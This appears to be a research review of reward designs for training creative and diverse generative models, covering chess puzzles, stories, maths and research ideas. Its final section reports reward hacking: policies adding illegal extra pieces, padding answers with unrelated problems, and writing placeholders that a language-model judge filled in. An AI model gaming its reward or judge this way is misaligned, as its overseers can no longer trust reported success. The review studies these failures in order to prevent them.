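In maths, two solutions can look different on the page and still use the same method. One student might solve $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$ by writing out every step of the quadratic formula, while another skips to the last line. Factoring the expression into $(x-2)(x-3)$ is a different approach. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, have a larger language model group a policy's solutions by overall strategy. They then multiply each solution's GRPO advantage by a weight

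$$w = \frac{1}{f^{\alpha}}$$

where $f$ is the number of solutions in the sample that use the same strategy, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (ordinary GRPO) to 1.

Suppose five of eight solutions use the quadratic formula, two factor the expression and one draws a graph. Six are correct, so each correct solution has an ordinary advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. With $\alpha = 1$, the advantage falls to 0.12 for a correct solution by formula and 0.29 for a correct one by factoring, while the graph, if correct, keeps 0.58. Unlike the blankets under DARLING, no correct solution loses probability for being common.

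The weighting has two weaknesses. First, it has no effect when all eight solutions are correct, because every advantage is then zero. It therefore can't encourage variety on problems that the policy always solves, where the policy has quite likely settled on one approach. Second, it also applies to wrong answers, so it penalizes mistakes more when the method is unfamiliar. A failed attempt at factoring gets −0.87, while a failed attempt with the formula gets −0.35. A designer could avoid this second weakness by weighting only the positive advantages, as GARDO does for images.

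Hu and colleagues measured the share of problems solved within a given number of attempts, averaged over all limits from 1 to 256 attempts. On AIME competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 30.2% before training, 27.3% after ordinary GRPO and 33.5% with the weighting. On maths questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 29.1%, 27.3% and 29.1%, so the weighting prevented the drop caused by GRPO but did not improve on the model before training.

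They also collected several human solutions to each of 20 AIME problems and checked which methods appeared in 32 attempts by the model. The trained model found more of them than the untrained model on four problems and equally many on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five human methods, up from two. If the models were equally good, the trained one would do better on all four by chance about one time in 16. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with ordinary GRPO, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the weighting and how much from training in general.

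### Genre, style, tone and names

A story has no single strategy, so *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) rewards variety in four features that a reader would notice. A language model labels each story with one of nine genres, one of three styles (descriptive, action or dialogue) and one of three tones (humorous, sombre or neutral), and lists the names in it. The policy writes ten stories per prompt, and a story scores higher the closer the number of stories sharing its label is to an even split. If eight of the ten are sombre, one is humorous and one is neutral, each sombre story scores 0.33 for tone and each of the others scores 0.67.

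The score for names is

$$R_{\text{names}} = (1 - \bar{s})^5$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average share of the other nine stories in which each name appears. For a story with two names, one unique and one that three other stories also use, $\bar{s}$ is 0.17 and the score is 0.40. An early version of this reward led the policy to fill its stories with names, so the final version limits how much a long list can help. A gate withholds all four diversity scores until a story passes at least two of three checks: that it follows the prompt, is complete, and contains no remarks about itself.

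The researchers first trained the model on extracts from 150 books. This weakened its ability to follow instructions, so they restored part of it by adding back 60% of the difference between the original chat model's weights and those of the version without chat training.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Genres in ten stories | Average diversity reward | Complete stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 1.9 | 0.38 | 73% |
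| After reading the books | 2.4 | 0.57 | 11% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 3.4 | 0.71 | 99% |

More than half of the rise in the diversity reward came before any reinforcement learning. When the researchers skipped training on the books and trained the chat model directly on the reward, its reward reached only 0.45. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy sometimes produces, and a chat model that almost always writes the same two genres produces few other outputs to reinforce.

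The human ratings matter more because the same kind of automatic judge supplied both the reward and the test. Three people rated each set of five stories for 30 prompts. The new method scored 3.87 out of 5 for diversity, and two rival training methods scored 2.95 and 2.82. Its stories were about as good as the better rival's.

### Training a model to give the guidance

In all three methods, the reward still makes particular answers more likely. Albalak and colleagues try to avoid this by training a model that never writes the answer. In their method, creative priming, a primer model reads the user's prompt and writes a few sentences of guidance, called a primer. A second, frozen model writes the response from the prompt and the primer. Both models start as copies of Qwen3-8B. During training, the primer model writes eight primers per prompt, the response model answers eight times with each,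 and GRPO updates only the primer model.

The reward for a primer is a product of six numbers between 0 and 1:

$$R = C \cdot D_{\text{within}} \cdot D_{\text{between}} \cdot J \cdot P_{\text{same}} \cdot P_{\text{other}}$$

- $C$ is the average, over the eight responses, of novelty times quality. Novelty is the embedding distance from eight answers that the original model gave before training, and quality is a reward model's score, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1.
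- $D_{\text{within}}$ is how much the eight responses differ from one another.
- $D_{\text{between}}$ is how much they differ from the responses to the other seven primers.
- $J$ is a judge's rating of the primer, for example for whether it is specific to the prompt and suggests a way of thinking.
- $P_{\text{same}}$ is how much the primer differs from the other primers for this prompt.
- $P_{\text{other}}$ is how much it differs from primers for other prompts, which discourages generic advice.

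Because the reward multiplies its terms, a primer that scores zero on any one of them gets no reward, however high its other scores. Doubling any term has the same effect, so doubling the distance between primers raises the reward as much as doubling the creativity of the responses.

In the test, each system gave 64 responses to each of 100 NoveltyBench prompts. A response counted as good if its rating was at least the original model's average for that prompt, and as novel if its distance from the closest of 64 original answers was at least 0.2. A classifier then counted the distinct responses among those that met both criteria. DGRPO, the simpler of the two direct methods, multiplies quality by the average embedding distance from the other responses. All three trained systems in the table were also rewarded for distance from the original answers.

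| System | Quality (of 100) | Distinct responses | Novel, good and distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.5 | 18.1 | – |
| Original model with an untrained primer model | 91.7 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| DGRPO | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Creative priming's lead over DARLING is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test prompts. It also seems to reflect the content of the responses more than their form. DARLING's responses were over 50% longer than the original model's, and 86% of them contained lists, while DGRPO's averaged 23 tokens. Creative priming also changed the use of common function words, a standard marker of style, less than either of the other two methods did.

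The trained primer model also worked with four commercial models that were not used in its training. The first two columns of numbers show the number of distinct responses, and the last three show how many of those were also novel and good. In "Several at once", a prompting method that needs no training, the model lists eight unlikely answers in one reply.

| Response model | Distinct, alone | Distinct, with primers | Several at once | Primers | Both |
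|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 10.1 | 16.8 | 32.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 6.0 | 26.8 | 6.3 | 17.9 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 32.3 | 7.6 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

Rated quality stayed the same or rose slightly with primers alone. The transfer is the best evidence that the primer model learned something general, because it couldn't have adapted to the quirks of models that weren't used in its training. Every answer requires a second round of text generation, and the response model is still limited by its own knowledge and skill.

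### The paradox one level up

Albalak and colleagues argue that creative priming avoids the paradox because it reinforces a process rather than any particular response. But a primer is also an output, and GRPO makes successful primers more likely to recur. If the primer model settled on one primer for each prompt, the responses would become less varied too. Two terms in the reward, $P_{\text{same}}$ and $P_{\text{other}}$, counter this by favoring varied primers, much as DARLING favors varied responses. The published ablations change the judge and remove the novelty term, but none removes these two terms, so it isn't clear how much of the result comes from the two-stage design and how much from rewarding variety among primers.

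Process and product are also hard to separate in practice. One prompt is about what a time traveller notices first on arriving in a new era. The primer includes advice to describe an object that shouldn't exist there, such as a hand-carved wooden tablet that glows with blue light. The response describes a hand-carved obsidian tablet with pulsing strands of metal. Most of that idea was already in the primer, so rewarding the primer makes the idea more likely to recur.

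Moving the problem of repetition from responses to primers still helps, because a repeated primer can lead to different responses. The separate stage is useful even without training a model to write primers. When DARLING's trained model wrote primers for the original model, the effective number of different responses that were novel and good was 3.2, compared with 2.6 when DARLING's model answered directly and 1.5 with an untrained primer model. The trained primer model reached 4.7. These figures support using two stages, but they are also evidence against the idea that rewarding responses teaches a model only to repeat them, since DARLING's model had learned something it could pass on through primers.

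Albalak and colleagues offer more evidence for the paradox. When they trained DGRPO with larger groups, the number of novel, good and distinct responses rose from 7.6 with groups of 8 to 15.3 with groups of 32, then fell to 9.7 with groups of 64. They take the fall as a sign that reinforcing more successes eventually harms creativity. That may be right, but between groups of 32 and 64, quality also fell from 81.5 to 69.1 while distance from the original answers kept rising. An ordinary trade-off between novelty and value, with too weak a penalty for bad answers, would produce the same results.

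A direct test of the paradox must follow a system over time. The experiment's 64 responses show the system at only one point, and the reference answers date from before training, so a response the system has already given a thousand times still counts as novel. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing each response with everything the system has produced so far. A designer could ask for 1,000 responses to one prompt and count how many of the last 64 differ from all the earlier ones. Creative priming might do well on this test, but a system that cycles through 45 good ideas would score close to zero.

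### Variety and novelty relative to people

A model's outputs can become more varied without becoming more novel relative to what people have produced. On AIME problems, Hu and colleagues counted only strategies that people had already written down, so none of the extra strategies they found was new. In Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's work, training raised the spread of a model's stories from 42% to 76% of that of human stories for the same prompts, but they report that the stories stayed as similar to human ones as before. They say their work addresses diversity, not creativity in the broader sense.

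Creative priming rewards novelty relative to the model's usual answers. When prompted to name a fighter from the UFC, the mixed martial arts league, the original model outputs Conor McGregor. With a primer, it outputs Royce Gracie, who won some of the league's first tournaments and is well known to keen fans. If a model's usual answers cover only a small part of what people would say, the easiest way for it to produce something very different is to give one of the other answers people would give. Albalak and colleagues cite studies in which models' research ideas were less original than people's and stayed close to familiar directions.

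Variety can still help someone looking for ideas that people would miss, because it supplies more candidates. Suppose 5% of a system's novel, good and distinct responses would occur to hardly anyone. A batch of 23 then has a 69% chance of containing at least one such response, and a batch of 16 has a 56% chance. The user would still need a way to recognise such a response, such as an estimate of availability.

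A more direct approach would be to replace the model's eight reference answers in creative priming with answers collected from people, and reward distance from the nearest one. The novelty term needs only a set of answers to measure distance from, so the rest of the method could stay the same. The primer model would then learn which advice leads a response model away from what people usually say. However, even eight human answers for each of the 21,075 training prompts would mean collecting nearly 170,000 answers.

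## A worked case: training a generator of creative chess puzzles

In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) defined creativity, trained a model to compose chess puzzles, and tested the results with human experts. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, worked with positions in which the solver has to find the best move. They had to consider both whether a puzzle works, which a program can check, and whether it is beautiful, which is a matter of taste.

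### Four requirements

The researchers wanted each puzzle to be counter-intuitive, new and beautiful, and to have a single solution. They checked for a single solution with Stockfish, a chess engine that looks ahead through possible moves and estimates each side's chances. On a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), the best move had to score at least 0.5 higher than the second-best. For example, if the best move scores 0.80, the position passes when the second-best scores 0.18, but fails when it scores 0.35, because a solver who misses the intended move still has a good position.

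A counter-intuitive move looks bad at first but turns out to be best. Feng and colleagues approximated a player's first impression of a move with a shallow engine search and the move's true value with a deep one. Suppose a player can give up the queen and force checkmate five moves later. A search that stops after two moves finds only the loss of the queen, but a deep enough search also finds the checkmate. The implausible-utility account of creativity similarly compares beliefs before and after a test, which correspond here to the results of the shallow and deep searches.

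One measure of this gap is how much the engine's evaluation of the best move changes between the two searches. Another is the depth, in half-moves (one move by one side), at which the engine first picks that move.

### Tuning on 84 examples

To choose between the measures, the researchers collected 39 positions that they considered appealingly counter-intuitive and 45 that they did not. The positions came from chess books, the chess site Lichess and early samples from their own model. They looked for the weighted combination of measures that best ranked the first group above the second, then tested it on another 41 positions, of which 21 were good.

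They scored each ranking by its average precision. For each good example, they calculated the share of good examples among the positions ranked at or above it, then averaged these shares. If the good examples come first, third and fourth, the shares are 1, 0.67 and 0.75, and the average is 0.81. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ordering of the 41 test positions would score about 0.55.

| Measure used for ranking | Average precision on the test positions |
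|---|---|
| Whether the position has a single solution | 0.38 |
| Change in evaluation between shallow and deep search | 0.32 |
| Depth at which the evaluation settles | 0.34 |
| Depth at which Stockfish first picks the best move | 0.74 |
| The same depth, with a penalty for captures (the version used) | 0.74 |

The obvious measure, the change in evaluation, did worse than a random ordering, perhaps because routine tactics change the evaluation a lot too. Nearly all the useful information was in how long the engine took to find the move. A follow-up study, Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, writes the final score as

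$$r = 0.8 \cdot \frac{d}{50} - 0.1 \cdot \frac{c}{9}$$

where $d$ is the depth at which Stockfish first picks the best move and $c$ is the value of any piece the move captures, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen. A position counts as counter-intuitive if $r$ exceeds 0.1. A move that captures nothing therefore passes if the engine first picks it at depth 7 or later, but a move that captures a queen needs depth 13.

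A precision of 0.74 means that, on average, the researchers had rejected about a quarter of the positions ranked at least as high as a good example. The score is therefore informative but far from reliable, and 41 positions are too few to estimate its precision accurately. False positives would probably be more common in a model's raw output, where good positions are rare, than in this test, where half the positions were good.

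Across about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, the score had a correlation of 0.34 with a puzzle's difficulty rating and 0.02 with its popularity among players. A policy trained on this score learns to make harder puzzles, but not necessarily more enjoyable ones.

### The reward and its filters

The generator was a transformer with 200 million parameters that writes a chess position as a string of characters. It first learned to imitate 4.4 million Lichess puzzles. It then produced a million positions, of which 99% were legal and 23% had a single solution, but only 0.22% were also counter-intuitive. Feng and colleagues call a position a puzzle if it has a single solution and is counter-intuitive, and "qualified puzzle" means the same here.

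In reinforcement learning, a qualified puzzle earned 1, any other legal position earned 0, and an illegal one earned −2. This is a gate with no bonus behind it, so a position that barely passes earns as much as a brilliant one. Beauty had no place in the reward. Novelty entered through three filters, and a qualified puzzle that failed any of them earned 0:

- **Board distance.** The position has to differ by about six pieces or more from the other qualified puzzles in the batch and from a sample of 2,000 earlier ones.
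- **Solution distance.** The solution has to begin with a different move from theirs.
- **Entropy.** The policy's average uncertainty while writing the position has to exceed a threshold. Low uncertainty suggests that the policy is reproducing something it has learned by heart.

The reference set therefore consisted mostly of the policy's own earlier successes. The researchers also initially added 100,000 qualified Lichess puzzles to it and used a KL penalty to keep positions similar to those in real games.

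### Three failures

Feng and colleagues first trained without the filters and with only a small entropy bonus. Within several hundred steps the reward rose to nearly 1, because the policy kept producing the same qualified puzzle. Later it produced mostly illegal positions. A larger entropy bonus prevented the collapse, but the policy crammed the board with pieces and its average reward never rose above zero.

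They then added the filters one at a time. The entropy filter withholds the reward when entropy is below a threshold but, unlike the bonus, does not increase the reward for extra entropy above it. On its own, it only partly prevented the collapse. Adding the board-distance filter made training stable for the first time, but the policy learned to rearrange irrelevant pieces around the same trick. The third filter, which compares solutions, prevented this. With all three filters, training stayed stable for 5,000 steps, after which the reward and the entropy began to swing in opposite directions.

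The second failure was that the policy added extra pieces, which raised both the reward and the entropy. A position with two white queens or three black knights can be legal, because pawns can promote, but nearly 35% of the policy's positions came to contain more pieces than a chess set provides. The researchers gave such positions no reward, which cut the share to about 5%. The KL penalty also helped when its weight was high enough. In runs with a higher entropy bonus, the entropy surged at a weight of 0.01 but stayed down at 0.03.

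The third failure was harder to fix. A player in check has to respond at once, so a losing side can postpone defeat by giving pointless checks. Each check and its reply delay the decisive moment by two half-moves. If the engine then finds the solution two half-moves later, the score rises by 0.032, so three such checks alone bring a position almost to the threshold of 0.1. Crowded boards also slow the engine down because it has more lines to search. A person would find many of these puzzles tedious.

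A rule can forbid a third knight, but it is hard to write one that separates surprising moves from those that merely take a long time to calculate. The diversity filters and realism rules reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, so the researchers relied on people to judge the remaining cases. They suggest that future work could use an engine such as Maia, which imitates human play. A reward could then favour winning moves that people would rarely consider, which is much closer to measuring surprise.

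### What the ablations add

In one ablation experiment, the researchers kept the filters but stopped updating the policy. It found fewer and fewer new puzzles until the rate approached zero. With updates, it kept finding more, because each success removed the reward for similar positions and pushed the search elsewhere. A designer who wants to keep getting new outputs may therefore have to keep training, since any saved version of the policy will eventually run out of them.

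Another ablation skipped the Lichess puzzles and started from random weights. That policy never produced a valid board, so it had nothing to learn from. Reusing each batch of positions for four updates made the reward highly unstable, so the researchers used one update per batch.

### More qualified puzzles

After training, 2.5% of the policy's positions were qualified puzzles, up from 0.22%. The best of the models trained only on Lichess puzzles reached 0.4%, and 2.1% of the positions in the Lichess collection qualified.

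The share of positions with a single solution stayed at around 20%, so nearly all the improvement came from the counter-intuitiveness test. Among positions with one solution, the share that were counter-intuitive rose from about 1% to about 12%. The positions also became more varied during training, but three checkmate patterns disappeared from the policy's puzzles because the Lichess examples of those patterns failed the counter-intuitiveness test.

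Feng and colleagues give error bars only for their human ratings, so it is unclear how much the 2.5% would vary between training runs. The figure also counts every position that meets the reward's own criteria, including any that pass because of pointless checks, so only people could judge whether the puzzles had become more creative.

### What eight experts thought

Eight strong players rated 40 puzzles, ten from each of four sources, in random order on a scale from 0 (poor) to 3 (perfect). All 40 had passed the two engine tests, and each source had the same mix of themes, such as sacrifices and interference. For Lichess and the trained policy, the researchers took the highest-scoring puzzles for those themes from a million positions. The "booklet" was a collection of AI-generated puzzles that people had selected.

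| Source | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess, selected automatically | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Trained policy, selected automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 |
| Booklet, selected by people | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 |

The standard deviations for creativity range from 0.20 to 0.39. If these describe the spread among the eight raters, each average has a standard error of roughly 0.1. In that case, the policy's lead of 0.4 over Lichess is probably real, but the booklet's lead of 0.09 over the books could easily be due to chance.

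The booklet's score also depends on a lot of human work. The researchers generated about 4 million positions with several methods, including models trained without reinforcement learning. They sorted the positions with programs that detect themes from the chess literature, ranked each group by the counter-intuitiveness score, and had experienced players review the top 50 and choose a few. The researchers needed the players because the detectors made mistakes, such as labelling a rook's retreat an "attacking withdrawal" when the rook was only preventing checkmate. Before the researchers introduced the themes, players at Google had found the top-ranked positions fun but less creative than those in chess books.

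The score of 2.48 reflects what skilled people can find in a very large set of generated positions. That is useful for anyone who wants a book of puzzles, but it doesn't mean that the trained policy composes better puzzles than people do. The policy's own score of 2.10 was below the books', and even that came from ten of the highest-scoring positions in a million. The experts rated no automatically selected puzzles from the model before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the ratings how much of the result comes from that training and how much from ranking a million positions and keeping the best.

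The comparison with books is biased in the other direction. A book puzzle qualified only if Stockfish confirmed that it had a single solution and a detector recognised its theme. Some failed, so the ten that remained may not have been the books' best.

### Reviews by three authorities

In *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*, Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025) sent the booklet to Amatzia Avni, an International Master for chess compositions, and the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler. All three praised it, but they rarely chose the same favourites. They agreed on one puzzle, in which White has two rooks beside the enemy king and a queen far away. White moves one rook so that Black can capture either rook, then retreats the queen to the corner of the board. Black takes both rooks, and the queen returns along the diagonal to win with only a bishop's help.

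Another puzzle combined two themes that Sadler said he had never seen together. A pawn becomes a knight instead of a queen, and the knight threatens a king hemmed in by its own pieces. His comment is direct evidence that the combination was new to an expert, which none of the distance filters measured. The reviewers also found some positions trivial or unrealistic and the collection less profound than traditional endgame studies. Levitt judged the endgame compositions "not yet at a prize-winning level".

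These reviews are weaker evidence than the ratings in some respects. The researchers had asked the three reviewers to pick favourites and explain their appeal, and the reviewers knew that the puzzles came from AI. Avni and Levitt had also written two of the books from which the team took its themes and some of its tuning examples, so the system was partly built to their taste. McShane (2025), a columnist outside the project, was less enthusiastic. In *AI puzzles*, he found many of the puzzles intriguing but "no match for the work of talented human composers" for now.

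### Asking for a particular kind of puzzle

In September 2026, Selkee and colleagues at Aalto University and Google DeepMind published a version that lets users choose a puzzle's themes, some of its pieces or its best move. It uses a diffusion model, which can fill in the squares in any order. The researchers released the model's weights, whereas Feng and colleagues had not released their code.

In the first of two training runs, a position that passed the filters earned $10r$, where $r$ is the counter-intuitiveness score. In the second, it earned $1 + 20r$. Part of the best move was also specified at random before the policy generated each position in the second run, so that the policy couldn't keep returning to the same solution.

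| Stage | One solution and the requested themes | Qualified puzzles | Average distance to the most similar solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.4% | 0.41% | 0.81 |
| First run | 16.4% | 0.85% | 0.76 |
| Second run | 42.3% | 0.23% | 0.88 |

The first run doubled the rate of qualified puzzles, but the solutions became less varied and the policy eventually collapsed. In the second run, the policy stayed stable for much longer and followed requests far better, but it produced fewer qualified puzzles than before training.

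The reward formulas may explain much of this difference. In the second run, positions that met the request averaged a score of about 0.0085. A position with that score earns 0.085 under the first formula, while one at the threshold of 0.1 earns 1, nearly 12 times as much. Under the second formula, they earn 1.17 and 3, so the harder puzzle earns only 2.6 times as much. The policy could then raise its average reward most easily by matching the request more often with simple puzzles. The runs differed in other settings too, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. The second run did achieve Selkee and colleagues' main aim, which was control.

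### Without a chess engine

The filters should be the easiest part of the method to apply in other fields. A designer training a story generator could store the stories that earned a reward and withhold the reward from any new story that resembles one of them in wording or plot. Both comparisons are needed because the generator could reuse a plot in new words, just as the chess policy got past the board filter by repeating an idea in different positions. But a chess engine can find the solution to a puzzle, while a designer would need another model to extract a story's plot or the comparison in a metaphor, and the policy could exploit that model's errors.

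A designer also needs no engine to start from human examples, forbid visible abuses such as extra pieces, or specify part of the answer at random. For instance, the designer could ask for a metaphor that compares sleep to something found in an office, then for one that compares it to something found at sea, to keep the model from repeating one successful image.

The search gap is harder to transfer. Feng and colleagues suggest using it in Go, automated theorem proving and prompting language models to think for longer. It could work for setting maths problems, because a proof checker can confirm the answer. A designer could reward problems that a solver fails with a little computing time but solves with a lot. This would also reward problems that only require long, dull calculations, much like the pointless checks, so the designer might also require the finished proof to be short.

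More computation can't reveal the right answer for a metaphor. A language model could rate the metaphor quickly and then again after long reasoning, but a higher second rating might be a mistake, and a policy could learn to write obscure text that causes such mistakes. Comparing the metaphor with people's answers would be a safer way to measure surprise.

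## How creativity rewards are gamed or misspecified

The chess policy earned rewards by adding spare queens and pointless checks, which satisfied the formula without improving the puzzles. This kind of reward hacking is also called *specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). A novelty reward can also fail when the policy does exactly what the designer asked for but nobody wants the result.

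### Why novelty is easy to earn

Most of what lies far from human work is worthless, so a policy can become more novel without learning anything useful. DIVER (Hu et al.) points out that a diversity reward is considerably easier to earn than a correctness reward, especially on hard problems. Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to a problem and all of them are wrong. None earns a correctness reward, so a novelty bonus that doesn't require correctness determines the whole update, and training makes the most novel wrong answer more likely.

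Measures of value are also least reliable far from known examples. For example, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, used GRPO to train a model that designs crystals. A design succeeded if it was new, differed from the model's other designs, and was stable or nearly so. A program estimated stability by comparing a crystal's energy with that of known materials made from the same elements, so almost any design looked stable when chemists knew few such materials.

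The policy exploited this in stages, and the researchers added a rule after each one:

1. The first reward had no upper limit for stability. The policy moved to compounds of lithium and oxygen for which the energy model gave absurdly low energies, so the researchers capped the reward.
2. The policy then moved to combinations of elements with few known materials. The researchers left a crystal out of the update if it had fewer than 12 known materials to compete with.
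3. Since those crystals could no longer lose reward, the policy drifted towards them. Nearly all the growth came from single elements, such as magnesium, packed in a new arrangement. The researchers gave every single-element crystal the penalty reward.

Before the third rule was added, the model's success rate on a public benchmark had risen from 13.4% to 37.6%, but 53.5% of the successes were repacked elements, which the benchmark counted as new materials. With all the rules in place, the success rate was 45.5%, and 0.4% of the successes were repacked elements. The first two rules each stopped one exploit but led to the next, so designers should expect to inspect the outputs again after every fix.

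Judges of text probably have the same weakness, because they have seen few examples of the writing that a novelty reward encourages. This is an inference from the crystal example, but it fits the earlier finding that models rated literary-sounding nonsense above plain prose.

Gaming is also harder to recognise when the aim is creativity. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. They place this trick on the same spectrum as AlphaGo's 37th move, since both were unexpected ways to score well, and they know of no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. In most training runs, designers can treat a bizarre output as a sign that something is wrong, but under a novelty reward they expect bizarre outputs.

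### Correct answers with something added

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained models to give $k$ responses that were both good and different. Leaving out the KL penalty, their method maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i + \alpha \ln\det(L + I)$$

Here $r_i$ is the quality of response $i$, and $L$ is a matrix of similarities between the responses' embeddings. Its determinant is large when the embeddings point in many different directions. Adding the identity matrix $I$ keeps the logarithm from falling to minus infinity when two responses are identical.

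On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the quality reward initially depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The policy learned to answer the question and then keep writing. One problem says that Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than she has silver coins, and asks for the total. The policy correctly answered 110, then started on an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five. The extra text didn't affect the correctness reward, but it changed the response's embedding and made the response look more different from the others.

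A correctness gate like the one in ExTra (Hu et al.) would not have helped, because these responses were correct.

The first fix was to multiply the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that irrelevant text would lower the reward. The policy got around this by adding text that was only superficially related to the prompt. When asked how many hours Bobby spends on lunches and breaks in five days, it correctly answered 5, then invented and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

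| Response | Similarity to the prompt | Diversity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Answer, then powers of five | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Answer, then Bobby's dog | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The exploit disappeared when Chen and colleagues replaced the answer check with a reward model that scored the whole response. The final model solved about as many problems as ordinary GRPO in one attempt (76.3% versus 76.8%) and more within ten attempts (91.2% versus 87.9%). But many reasoning tasks have only an answer check, which the researchers list as a limitation of their method.

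A designer who can check only the final answer could cut each response off after its first final answer before measuring diversity. Chen and colleagues don't report trying this. Cutting responses off would stop the policy from adding text at the end, but the policy might learn to put the irrelevant text before the answer.

### The judge that supplied the missing idea

In *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026), the exploit involved the judge's ability to write. The paper trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose new methods in response to research questions. The questions came from papers accepted at two AI conferences, excluding any that had appeared before the model's knowledge cutoff. A larger language model judged each idea against the abstract of the real paper, which the trained model never saw. The reward was 1 if the central method matched and 0 if it didn't.

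For about six passes through the training data, the average reward stayed near zero. Then it rose sharply, and by the eleventh pass it was close to 1. When the researchers read the outputs that had earned a reward, they found placeholders such as "... your answer here ..." where the ideas should have been. The exploit worked as follows:

1. The policy wrote a placeholder instead of an idea.
2. The judge had both the question and the paper's abstract in front of it, so it filled in the missing idea while reasoning.
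3. The judge compared the idea it had just written with the abstract and found a match.
4. The policy received a reward of 1 for an empty answer.

A reward curve that stays flat and then jumps to the maximum is a good reason to read the outputs. In this case, only reading them would have revealed the problem, because the average reward looked like success.

Salimi and colleagues report fixing the exploit by changing the judge, but don't describe the change. A program could reject that exact placeholder, but a vague sentence might also lead a judge to fill in the details. A more general but untested safeguard would be to have one model summarise the idea without seeing the abstract, then have a second model compare only the summary with the abstract.

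The researchers tried more than 50 prompts and several judge designs. One design rated novelty directly, as a peer reviewer might, but the policy learned to exploit it. The researchers chose to have the judge decide whether methods match, because language models recognise similarity more reliably than novelty. The final judge has two analysts, which debate whether there is a match, and an evaluator that reads the debate and decides.

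The designs were tested on 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled. Precision is the share of the judge's approvals that were right, and recall is the share of truly matching ideas that it approved. The last column is estimated from the published rates.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Wrong approvals / all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.69 | 28 / 67 |
| One model, one decision | 0.85 | 0.49 | 5 / 32 |
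| Novelty review in several stages | 0.90 | 0.42 | 3 / 26 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 / 17 |

Salimi and colleagues sensibly favoured precision, because reinforcing an exploit through a wrong approval is worse than losing a good idea through a wrong rejection. But a precision of 1.00 based on about 17 approvals is weaker evidence than it sounds. A judge that was wrong in 15% of its approvals would still get 17 right in a row about 6% of the time. Salimi and colleagues also used these 177 examples to refine the judge, so the test doesn't show how it would handle undiscovered exploits.

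Low recall also slows training. Suppose one idea in ten matches the paper and the policy writes eight ideas per question. A perfect judge would reward at least one idea on 57% of questions. With a recall of 0.30, that falls to 22%, and the policy would learn nothing from the remaining questions.

### Does matching a human idea reward novelty?

A reward for matching ideas in published papers favours ideas that are new to the model, because the model wasn't trained on those papers. It can't favour ideas that people would miss, because at least one team has already had each rewarded idea. An idea that nobody has published earns no reward, even if it is better than the published ones.

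The reward may favour the more obvious of several good approaches. Suppose 60% of the teams able to write a good paper on a question would choose approach A, 30% would choose B and 1% would choose C. The policy has no information about which team's paper is the target, so proposing A earns 0.6 on average, B earns 0.3 and C earns 0.01, and the policy learns to propose A. This argument is an inference, but Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their reward might favour proposals that resemble well-known work. In the backtest by Artiles and colleagues, the search for overlooked ideas matched few later papers, which also suggests that finding overlooked ideas and matching later papers can be different aims.

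Matching can still improve a model that starts with dull ideas. Experts in AI rated ideas for 30 open research questions on a scale from 1 to 5. After training, the model's average score rose from 2.83 to 3.43 for novelty and from 2.93 to 3.38 for effectiveness, but fell slightly for feasibility, from 3.29 to 3.13. The trained model had written ten ideas per question and chosen the one it rated most novel, an advantage the untrained model apparently didn't have.

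A matching reward is therefore best understood as a way to teach a model to propose ideas like those in good recent papers. Rewarding ideas that people would miss requires a separate reward term, and the judge's precision on matching doesn't indicate how reliable that term would be.

### A catalogue of exploits

| Failure | Cause | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Novelty outweighs value | Quality falls while novelty keeps rising | Gate the bonus or lower its weight |
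| Padding | The novelty measure includes text that the value check ignores | Responses get longer and drift off the subject | Score the whole response for value and limit its length |
| Surface variation | The measure responds to wording, format or language | The same idea appears in many versions | Group outputs by meaning, and penalise cosmetic changes |
| Repetition of one winner | The reward doesn't compare an output with the policy's other outputs | Most samples give the same answer | Reward rarity among current and past outputs |
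| Flattery of the judge | The judge has predictable tastes | The judge's ratings rise but people's don't | Check with people, a second judge or a test that involves no judge |
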